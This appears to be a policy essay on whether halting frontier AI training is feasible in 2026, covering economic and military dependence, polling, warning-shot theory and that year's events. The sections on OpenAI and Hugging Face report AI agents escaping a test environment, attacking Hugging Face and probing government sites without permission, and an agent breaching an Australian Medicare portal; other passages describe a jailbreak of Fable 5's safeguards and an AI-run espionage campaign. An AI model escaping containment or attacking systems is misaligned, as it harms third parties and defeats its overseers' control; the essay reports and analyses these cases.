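Dependence on existing models can also be slow to undo. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees reported that it would take years to remove Chinese open models from American companies. Anyone can download and run an open model, so there is no central service to switch off. The chairmen wanted to restrict these models, which gave them some reason to stress how far they had spread. Carollo and colleagues cite data showing that fewer than 6% of businesses used platforms associated with open models in the first half of the year, though the models were gaining ground quickly among heavy users. If the chairmen are still right, withdrawing existing models would take a government a long time, but it could leave them in use if it only wanted to stop new ones.

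### What armed forces use now

Much of the AI that armies have used in combat is not frontier AI. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, uses specialised software to recognise objects in images from drones and satellites. An official at US Central Command told Bloomberg in February 2024 that such software had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes that month. These systems are far smaller than frontier models, and a halt to frontier training would not affect them.

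General-purpose models came later. In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and in December it launched a website intended to give about three million staff access to chatbots, though this is still mostly a plan for use. A dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use its models is better evidence of reliance. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Nolan notes that Anthropic and the Pentagon were still in a legal fight in October. The six-month period suggests that American forces used the models in work they could not drop at once, but that officials thought they could move it to another supplier fairly soon.

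It is much harder to tell what Chinese forces rely on. Reuters reported in October 2025 that some of the Chinese army's tenders named DeepSeek's models. This shows that the army wanted to buy them, but not that its units would struggle without them. The clearest case of operational use is a September 2025 espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, described by Woodward and Rogoyski. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Anthropic's own coding agent for an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and people had to check the agent's results because it invented some of them.

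On this evidence, armies do not appear to need the next frontier model in order to fight. If AI progress stopped, commanders would mostly lose improvements they were hoping for, and they would mind far more if the other side kept getting them. This judgement is less certain than the figures from Anthropic's accounts, because secret programmes might change it.

### Countries that use frontier AI but do not make it

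According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI and produce all fifty of the top-ranked models. Nearly everyone else rents access from abroad. The June order showed how quickly that access can disappear, and the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

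Woodward and Rogoyski distinguish between running models and training them. A country could build the means to run capable open models for its government and critical services for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Training its own frontier model would cost perhaps one to three billion dollars by late 2027, and keeping up would cost more each year. They consider this out of reach for countries starting with little, and think most of the economic value comes from running models anyway.

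These countries would therefore lose little from a halt to training, and some might gain. If the halt applied only to frontier models, countries that were behind could keep training less advanced ones, and catching up would become cheaper each year as algorithms improved. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would not allow this, because it sets a low cap on training.

The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, and Saudi Arabia plans to spend more than $100 billion, so both have a large stake in continued demand for computing. Taiwan makes the advanced chips that even the United States relies on. If frontier AI development stopped, Taiwan would keep its factories but might lose many of its orders.

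Cyber defence is the main reason the others might still object, because they would want the best available models if attackers had them too. Woodward and Rogoyski call this exposure "prospective rather than immediate", since most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as out-of-date software.

### A one-year stop

Suppose the United States and China agree to stop all new frontier training for a year, starting soon, every developer complies, and everybody believes the stop will end on time. Existing services keep running, and companies can still sell them and build software around them. The table gives rough losses based on further assumptions that are mostly guesses.

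| Who | Assumption | Loss over the year |
|---|---|---|
| The US economy | The data-centre boom ends, the gains in AI shares vanish and Furman's model is right | About 0.5% of GDP, or $170 billion |
| Anthropic | Revenue grows by 5% a quarter from its third-quarter level instead of 15% | About $20 billion in sales ($76 billion instead of $96 billion) |
| Anthropic's shareholders | All future profits arrive a year late, and investors discount them at 10% a year | About 9% of a $1.5 trillion company, or $140 billion |
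| Makers of chips and other equipment | The five big cloud companies would have spent $800 billion again and cancel a quarter of it | $200 billion in orders, about $150 billion of it outside the US if 75% is imported |
| Businesses that use AI | Prices and service stay as they are | Whatever the next models would have added |
| US and Chinese forces | Both sides comply and can check that the other does | Better models, with little change in the balance between them |
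| Most other countries | They keep access to existing models | Little |

These losses overlap, so they cannot be added up. The first row is deliberately pessimistic, since a one-year stop would not necessarily end the whole building boom. Even so, $170 billion is only about $500 per American. For comparison, US output fell by about 2% in 2020, the year of the COVID-19 lockdowns.

The estimate for shareholders is the least reliable because it depends on how long investors expect the stop to last. If they thought it would last, they might value Anthropic as a business that would not release better models. At ten times its present annual revenue, it would be worth about $670 billion, 55% less than at its listing. A one-year stop could therefore do as much financial damage on the first day as a permanent one if nobody believed the end date. Governments could limit the damage by making the date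 credible, but that would make it harder to extend the stop if the models still seemed unsafe.

Most of Anthropic's computing power goes to research, which would largely stop in a halt, but if 70% of that spending were fixed, the company would save only 30 cents on each dollar. It could use the idle chips to serve more customers or rent them out, but every other developer would be trying to do the same, and rents would fall. Some companies might fail, particularly those that had borrowed to build for a single customer, and governments might have to rescue their services.

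### Whether this is enough to block a halt

Judging by these figures, dependence in late 2026 would make a halt to training expensive but would not prevent it. The largest identifiable losses would fall on investors, lenders and equipment makers, many of them abroad, while most users would notice very little at first. The figures do not show whether governments could resist pressure from those companies. This conclusion is most likely to be wrong if a halt led to a financial crisis, a risk that Furman's model is not designed to capture and that the Bank of England takes seriously. A government planning for a halt would want to know who had lent what to whom, which is currently difficult to find out.

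Financial dependence on continued AI progress is growing fast. The big cloud companies' investment and their AI bonds are each roughly doubling in a year, and contracts such as Anthropic's commit companies to spending years ahead. If the total cost of stopping grew as fast, the perceived benefit in the threshold model would have to more than double every year to catch up.

But investment can't keep doubling for long. Furman puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5% of American GDP, and three more doublings would take it to 20%. Van Nieuwerburgh projects much slower growth, with investment averaging 3.6% of GDP from 2025 to 2032. That would still come to about $10.3 trillion in total, so debts could keep growing long after annual spending levelled off.

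Everyday use has more room to grow, because most firms have barely started using AI. Anthropic's revenue still rose by 45% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. If use keeps spreading while investment levels off, more of the world's dependence on AI will be on models that already exist. A halt to training would not affect people's use of those models, but a halt that also required switching off the most dangerous ones would become much harder each year.

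## Whether public alarm becomes political priority

Investment in future AI models is roughly doubling every year. Public worry about AI is growing much more slowly, and in the United States it has barely changed since a jump in 2023. But governments respond more to how prominent an issue is than to how much people worry about it, and an issue can suddenly become prominent while worry stays flat. A single event can move a long-standing worry to the top of the agenda, and another event can displace it.

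### How attention turns into law

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, draws on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon found that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Officials notice some problems and forget others. Specialists spend years refining proposals that nobody in power wants yet. Elections and shifts in the national mood change what politicians can gain by acting. A new law becomes likely when somebody brings the three together, often by presenting an existing proposal as the answer to a problem that has just become urgent.

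Kingdon calls such an opportunity a policy window. It is usually much shorter than the period in which a halt to AI is feasible, and several might open and close during that period. Campaigners therefore need to have a proposal ready beforehand that specialists consider workable and affordable. A requirement to test models meets those conditions more easily than a halt does, so Congress would probably turn to it first after an incident.

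Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events, the sudden and visible harms that open many policy windows. Congress had been arguing about oil-spill liability for about fifteen years when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. Hurricanes often did far more damage but changed federal policy less, partly because few people had organised to demand better preparation for them. After earthquakes, by contrast, scientists and engineers were ready with proposals.

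The Oil Pollution Act required double hulls on tankers and made companies pay more for spills. It did not try to reduce the use of oil, which the whole economy needed. An AI accident could easily lead to a similar law that makes AI products safer while frontier development continues.

Anthony Downs's article *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) explains why attention fades. At first only experts are alarmed. Then the public discovers the problem and expects to solve it quickly. Enthusiasm cools once people realise how much a solution would cost and how many of them benefit from the problem's cause. Interest declines, and for a long time the issue gets only occasional attention. Growing dependence on AI would presumably make enthusiasm cool faster, since more people would find they had something to lose.

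Downs thought that agencies governments create during the enthusiastic period usually survive it, as the US Environmental Protection Agency, founded in 1970, did. He also expected the cycle mainly with problems that hurt a minority while most people are comfortable. If AI took most people's jobs, it would no longer fit that description, and public interest might last.

Incidents also change what campaigners have to ask of governments. Governments are bad at acting on forecasts, but *Preparing for a warning shot* points out that after an incident they only have to respond to a failure that has already happened. But a near miss can reassure people. According to *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, some people treat the nuclear near misses of the Cold War as proof that there was little to worry about, because none of them led to the bombing of a city.

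### What Americans tell pollsters

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published by the research website Our World in Data, compares five American surveys, leaving out polls that anyone can sign up to answer. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive. The wording of the questions mostly affected how many people took a side. When Pew Research Center offered "equally concerned and excited" as an answer, 37% chose it.

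Two polls from September 2026 asked about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports one by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. The other, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also asked about the danger to human survival.

| Question | Pollster, date and sample | Answers |
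|---|---|---|
| Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 adults | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | Quinnipiac University, September 2026, US adults | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 25% not so concerned or not at all |
| What should US companies do about the pace of AI development? | Quinnipiac University, September 2026, US adults | 47% slow down, 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated |
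| Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | Pew, 22–28 June 2026, 3,488 adults | 52% more concerned, 37% equally, 9% more excited |
| Is AI good or bad for society? | Ipsos, 9–13 October 2026, 2,545 adults | 17% "extremely bad", 2% "extremely good" |

The question about human survival was about AI that "could potentially" threaten people, and the 73% figure includes everyone who is only somewhat concerned, so even mild worry counts. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a lower number in the same month. A majority probably worries about extinction to some degree, but I would not read much into the difference between 63% and 73%.

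Quinnipiac also asked which danger worried people more, and 52% chose people using AI to do harm, while 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. The main argument for a halt is that superintelligence could escape human control, but that is the main worry of only a minority.

Few voters seem to want an AI race. When Fox News asked them to choose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, about eight in ten chose careful development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. If the United States does race, the pressure will come mostly from officials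 and companies.

Ipsos surveyed 32 countries for *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* and found people in Europe and North America more nervous about AI, and people in Asia and Latin America more excited. Gallup found a similar pattern, with more fear in wealthy countries where many people use AI daily (Gault 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*), so heavy use does not seem to reassure people. China matters most for a halt, and in Ipsos's 2024 survey 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the population as a whole, but there is still little sign that a worried public is pushing Beijing towards a halt.

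### The same question over several years

In Pew Research Center's annual surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023 and has changed little since, at 51%, 50% and 52% in the next three years (*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026).

The jump came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The answers had hardly changed by June 2026, even though AI had gone from drafting passable essays to doing most of the work in an espionage campaign. Worry seems to have risen in one step and then levelled off, whereas the threshold model assumed that the perceived benefit of stopping grows steadily.

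Pew's latest survey came just before the Hugging Face breach and the warnings that followed, but Quinnipiac asked a different question both before and after. In March, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and in September 53% did. The share who think AI is moving too fast also looks stable, at 63% in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 64% in AP-NORC's September poll, though Pew let people say they were unsure. The summer's incidents apparently changed what AI executives said much more than what the public thought.

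These questions could miss rising alarm, because people who were already more concerned than excited cannot tell Pew that they are now terrified. Fear about jobs has also grown. TechSpot reports that 71% expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% two years earlier.

The two parties' supporters have also moved apart. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. A partisan divide could make AI a more prominent issue by giving Democrats a reason to campaign on it. But a halt that only one party supported might not survive the next change of government.

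### Whether AI decides votes

People can call AI very important and still vote on other issues, such as food prices. Asking them to name the country's most important problem is a better test of political priority, and Gallup does this regularly without suggesting answers. Up to the end of 2025, about 1% or fewer named AI or technology, though the figure has probably risen since.

Even among worries about AI, practical ones tend to come first. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 29% said higher electricity costs were their biggest concern, 24% chose blackouts and 21% chose job losses. In the same poll, 37% said they would support a new data centre in their area, but support fell to 23% if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50.

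If $5 a month can change so many minds, support for a halt might also shrink once people saw how it would hurt their pensions. Pollsters often ask whether people would accept slower AI development, but the losses from that would fall on other people.

It is hard to tell from the results of the November 2026 midterm elections whether worry about AI moved votes. Ortutay and Sanders reported in October that data centres were prominent in major races, but the president's party lost House seats in all but two midterms from 1946 to 2022, so a swing against it needs no special explanation. Voters unhappy about AI also had no obvious party to choose. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

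An exit poll in which many voters named AI as their main issue would be stronger evidence for the claim, as would a larger swing in places with planned data centres than in similar places without them. The campaign suggests that candidates thought data centres could win or lose votes, which matters because politicians act on what they believe voters care about. But people who voted against a data centre may have been concerned about electricity bills, noise or farmland rather than AI.

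Many worried people also doubt that anything can be done. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he feared losing his job to self-driving trucks and had no control over any of it. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters doubt the federal government can regulate AI properly, about the same share as in 2023.

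### COVID-19 as a test

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI used the COVID-19 pandemic to predict how governments would respond to an AI disaster. In early 2021 he had advised effective altruists, members of a movement to do as much good as possible, to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI. An obvious first step was to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more infectious or deadly to study them.

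Soares thought this should have been far easier than restraining AI. Only a few researchers wanted to do the work, and no large industry depended on it. AI has enormous economic interests behind it, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract. Yet by October 2022, after a pandemic that had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". Soares concluded that anyone who expects governments to act sensibly after a warning shot must explain why sensible advisers would have so much more influence by then.

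The history of gain-of-function research is a little more encouraging. In October 2014, the US government paused funding for some of this research, within months of safety lapses at government laboratories in which nobody died. It lifted the pause in 2017. In May 2025, five years after the COVID-19 pandemic began, President Trump ordered a new pause on funding for dangerous research of this kind. Minor accidents therefore led to a pause much faster than a pandemic did, though neither led to a worldwide ban.

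Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, replied to Soares's LessWrong post that COVID-19 is only one example and that governments can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. He therefore thought there was still some hope, perhaps 10%, that they would behave sensibly about AI. Other commenters suggested counterexamples, including the response to the September 11 attacks, the repair of computer systems before the year 2000 and the slow spread of nuclear weapons.

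These examples show that governments can act, but most did not require anyone to give up something valuable. Kaj Sotala recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg concluding that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them". Chemical weapons were not very effective in modern war, and manufacturers could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Nuclear weapons are an exception, since many states wanted them. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop others from getting them, and had the power to pressure their allies.

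Lockdowns are probably the best reply to Soares, since they cost far more than banning a few experiments would have. But they responded to an emergency already under way, and governments did much less to prevent the next one. Commenters on the post recalled that President Biden's main spending bill originally included $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, which Congress removed. One blamed a lack of grassroots support.

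A halt to frontier AI would mostly be meant to prevent future harm. It would resemble a lockdown only if AI were already doing visible harm that would continue until someone stopped it.

Some AI safety researchers, including Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, hoped a warning shot would persuade AI companies to take the risks more seriously, and had never expected it to make governments act. Altman and Amodei changed their positions in 2026, which partly supports this view, although their companies kept building AI.

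### What a warning shot would have to do

A warning shot can lead to a halt only if it happens while a halt is still feasible. People must feel it all at once and be surprised enough to change their minds. They must also blame AI, turn against its development and have a suitable policy available. The table applies these conditions to a cyberattack in which AI helps somebody shut down power, water or fuel supplies.

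| Condition | Would the attack meet it? |
|---|---|
| It is likely to happen | Yes. Hackers have already attacked power grids and a pipeline without AI, and AI makes such attacks easier. |
| It comes early enough | Probably, because it does not require superintelligence. |
| People feel it | It depends on the disruption. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline caused fuel shortages across the south-eastern United States. A 2015 attack cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people elsewhere remember it. |
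| It is sudden | Perhaps not. A long series of small attacks could get people used to them. |
| It is surprising | Only if the damage, or AI's part in it, is much greater than people expect. |
| People blame AI | Probably, if investigators find clear traces of AI agents. |
| People turn against AI development | Doubtful. Many would want better AI to defend against the next attack. |
| A suitable policy is ready | Partly. MIRI has drafted a halt agreement, but new security rules would be easier to pass. |

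The attack is weakest at turning people against AI development. A biological weapon made with AI might be no better at this, because AI companies could present it as a reason to develop AI faster, as *Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It) warns.

Needing eight conditions at once makes success unlikely even if each one looks easy. If each had an independent 80% chance, a given warning shot would succeed only about 17% of the time. There may be several warning shots, though, and with five, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 60%. That estimate is too high if people get used to incidents. But an attack severe enough to shock people is also more likely to turn them against AI, so the conditions are not independent.

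Eli Lifland made a similar estimate in reply to Soares, based on quick guesses. He put the chance of at least one warning shot at 75%, the chance that people worried about AI would have a good plan at 50%, the chance that they would have enough influence to carry it out at 35%, and the chance that the plan would then turn a catastrophe into a good future at 5%. Multiplied together, these give about 0.7%. Because the last number is so low, the total would be less than 4% even with a perfect plan and unlimited influence. On this estimate, most of the difficulty would remain after campaigners had won the political argument.

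### Jobs, data centres and a halt

Worry is most likely to become law when an event makes people feel the harm, somebody has a proposal ready, and politicians expect to gain by supporting it. In late 2026 Americans are already worried, but they mostly favour proposals that fall short of a halt. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 30% wanted companies to stop until the safety of powerful systems could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. When Senator Chris Van Hollen said in September that "we need to pump the brakes", he asked for mandatory safeguards and testing.

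Worry about jobs gives only weak support to a halt in training new models, because existing models would keep replacing workers. The workers with the most to gain from a halt are those the next model would replace, but they may not know that they are in that group.

Opposition to data centres could have more effect on frontier AI, because developers need them to train new models. Residents who only wanted lower electricity bills could end up limiting the computing power available for training. But a company could often satisfy them by paying for its own power supply, or build somewhere else. Even a national ban on construction would leave existing data centres running, and developers would keep using them more efficiently as algorithms improved. A ban would also be a poorly targeted way to slow frontier development, because it would restrict the computing power available to ordinary users.

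Safety standards could be the more direct route to a halt. If Congress required developers to show that a model was safe before training a more powerful one, and none could, frontier training would stop even though most voters had never asked for that. This would be a conditional pause, a commitment made in advance to stop at a stated threshold of capability or risk. A law that only required companies to publish their test results could just as easily be called a safety standard, but it would not stop training.

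## What happened in 2026 when warnings came

In June 2026 the US government restricted the release of frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. After the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks. A developer that can't freely release a model loses sales but can still use the model internally and build the next one, so frontier AI slows down only if somebody limits development too. The US government did not limit development by law in 2026, although both companies limited their own for a few weeks at a time.

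### The June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

President Trump started with a voluntary scheme. On 2 June he signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners got them. Officials were to design a classified test of models' skill at cyberattacks to decide which models the scheme covered. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, quotes a clause ruling out any mandatory licence. Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but put it off. He reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

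On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government took a much less voluntary step and imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. The controls covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew both models from everybody because it could not check its customers' nationalities in real time.

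Anthropic said that day that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify some software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested weaker models, including a Chinese one, and found that they could identify the same flaws. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is right, the strongest legal action the US government took against a frontier model all year was a response to a fairly minor problem.

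By the time officials lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. It had also promised officials computing power for their own tests and earlier access to future models. The government does not seem to have wanted a long interruption. When it let some security teams back onto Mythos on 26 June, a Commerce Department spokesman told Fortune (2026) that officials had worked to keep America "the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security".

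While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed and opened a preview to about 20 companies on 26 June. OpenAI said in its announcement that it was limiting the preview at the government's request and did not think such a process "should become the long-term default".

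It lasted less than two weeks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the administration approved a broad launch on 7 July, and the public got the model on 9 July. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking to officials, and called the government's technical abilities "impressive". Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) notes that Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released updated models that same week.

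Neither restriction stopped anyone from training a model. The ban on foreign employees might have slowed Anthropic's research if it had lasted, since AI companies hire from all over the world, but it ended within three weeks. A long ban on releases would be more serious. Anthropic warned that if officials treated every company as they had treated Fable, they would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Developers would then have less revenue to pay for new models, and investors would have less reason to make up the difference. A limit on releases can therefore limit development too, but probably over years rather than weeks.

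### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 20 July, eleven days after GPT-5.6 went on sale, OpenAI discovered that its agents were attacking Hugging Face and shut the agents down. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of agents had escaped OpenAI's closed test environment and hundreds had joined the attack. One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the government had just cleared for release.

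The June scheme is about what customers and foreign states might do with a finished model, but developers can lose control of a model before it reaches any customer. The Hugging Face attack came from inside the developer, during testing. A stricter rule on release would not have prevented it, so the attack does not mean the officials had done their job badly.

After its two-week pause, OpenAI announced better security on 18 August. It also admitted to dozens of other incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. Information Age reported in November that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian portal for Medicare data in June, but that nobody told the government until September. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

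On 20 September, despite the new security, another agent under test got onto the internet without permission, and OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company also expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

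The second pause lasted about four weeks. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted after cutting its training systems off from the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that the company first had its strongest models attack the new defences, and describes weaknesses they found.

These two pauses are the clearest cases in 2026 of a warning that slowed development. They are conditional pauses of a sort, because OpenAI stopped when something went wrong and said what would have to change before it started again. But OpenAI decided when to stop and when the conditions had been met, and no rival had to stop with it. OpenAI also fixed only part of what had gone wrong. A better enclosure makes escape harder, but it leaves open why the agents attacked a company that nobody had asked them to attack.

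### The letter, the September essay and the lawsuit

The July letter from AI company staff came out eight days after OpenAI found the attack. On its first day, 1,134 people signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Since the letter asked only for a way to slow down, a company could support it without changing what it was doing.

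Amodei's September essay went further. He had changed his mind because of the speed of recent progress, which he put down mostly to recursive self-improvement, and because of the Hugging Face attack. The attack had hurt nobody, but he worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of more capable agents might be able to take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

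Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Then companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI, and finally their governments would seek an agreement with China. He said explicitly that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

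The second step raised competition law problems almost immediately. A group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, according to the Associated Press. They claimed that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman, who also supported slowing down, said that safety work did not have to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

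Altman is right about work that a company can do alone, such as improving its own security. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to competitors that do not, which is why Amodei wanted an agreement. Even if the subscribers lose, their suit gives every company's lawyers a reason to advise against such an agreement. Only the government could therefore organise a slowdown safely, and in September its head did not want to organise one.

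Trump thought the fears were overblown. He told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that people wanted to stop its progress "because we're leading China by a lot". On 29 September he and six AI companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

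That description of what the accord required is fair, but it may understate what could follow. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, and Amodei later noted with approval that it favoured something like his embedded evaluators. Binding audits would not slow anybody down by themselves, but they would give outsiders a way to learn of the next escape before the company chose to announce it. Transluce, an independent research firm, had already found evidence of some incidents that OpenAI had not confirmed.

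Members of Congress mostly asked for mandatory testing and safeguards. Senator Sanders went furthest, with a bill to ban superintelligence that had not become law by December. The ban would have been much closer to a halt than anything the companies or the White House proposed. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the states were still leading on AI regulation at the end of November, while Washington argued over whether a federal law should override state laws.

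### Talks between the United States and China

In the same week that Trump ruled out brakes on AI, he agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about its dangers. The two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but did not say what these were. The Chinese account said that AI should remain "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America could not find this in any of the written statements.

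None of this limited how either country trains its models, and a country can report accidents through the incident channel while it keeps racing. Still, if an AI system attacked Chinese computers, Beijing might suspect the American government, and a quick explanation through the channel could prevent a dangerous reaction. Using the channel might also give officials some practice at telling each other embarrassing things, which they would need under any agreement to stop.

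Each government also had reason to suspect that a slowdown would help the other. Trump thought it would give up an American lead. China called the American companies' campaign a "Cold War tactic". The two governments can't both be right about who would gain, but neither will agree to a slowdown it expects to lose from.

### Anthropic's delay and its critics

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular incident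 prompted the decision. Both of OpenAI's pauses, by contrast, followed an escape.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After it trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei called this a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

The wait will slow Anthropic's research very little at the present pace. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model makes research 20% faster than the last. Using the old model for another 14 days would set research back by a little over two days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the delay would be a week, and it could never exceed two weeks per model. But if AI became able to produce a better successor every fortnight, the same rule could nearly double the time between models. The rule is therefore a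 weak limit now, but it would become much stronger in the situation it is meant for, provided that Anthropic still obeyed it when the temptation to drop it was greatest.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's promises alongside an outline for a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and a rule for pacing the frontier. The last would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Amodei wanted states to be free to go further in most areas. Such a law would be a conditional pause, even though he considered stopping AI infeasible and undesirable. He presumably expected careful developers to meet the conditions.

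Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay of their own that day. They proposed shared safety standards and adjustable limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Taken literally, a limit on intelligence is a bigger concession than a six-week delay, because it implies that there are models nobody should build. But the limit was only a proposal, while Anthropic had already delayed its run.

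Some critics think Amodei's approach is too weak for the danger he describes. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* made this case about an earlier essay, in which he wanted to start with transparency laws and add stricter ones as evidence came in. He also thought powerful AI was one or two years away, which is too little time for governments to pass several rounds of legislation. Amodei seems to agree that governments are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared them to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a whole day to greet another tree. By November he was asking for mandatory testing and for the power to block training, so he had accepted much of the criticism. The timing problem remained, because Congress had not passed even the weaker laws.

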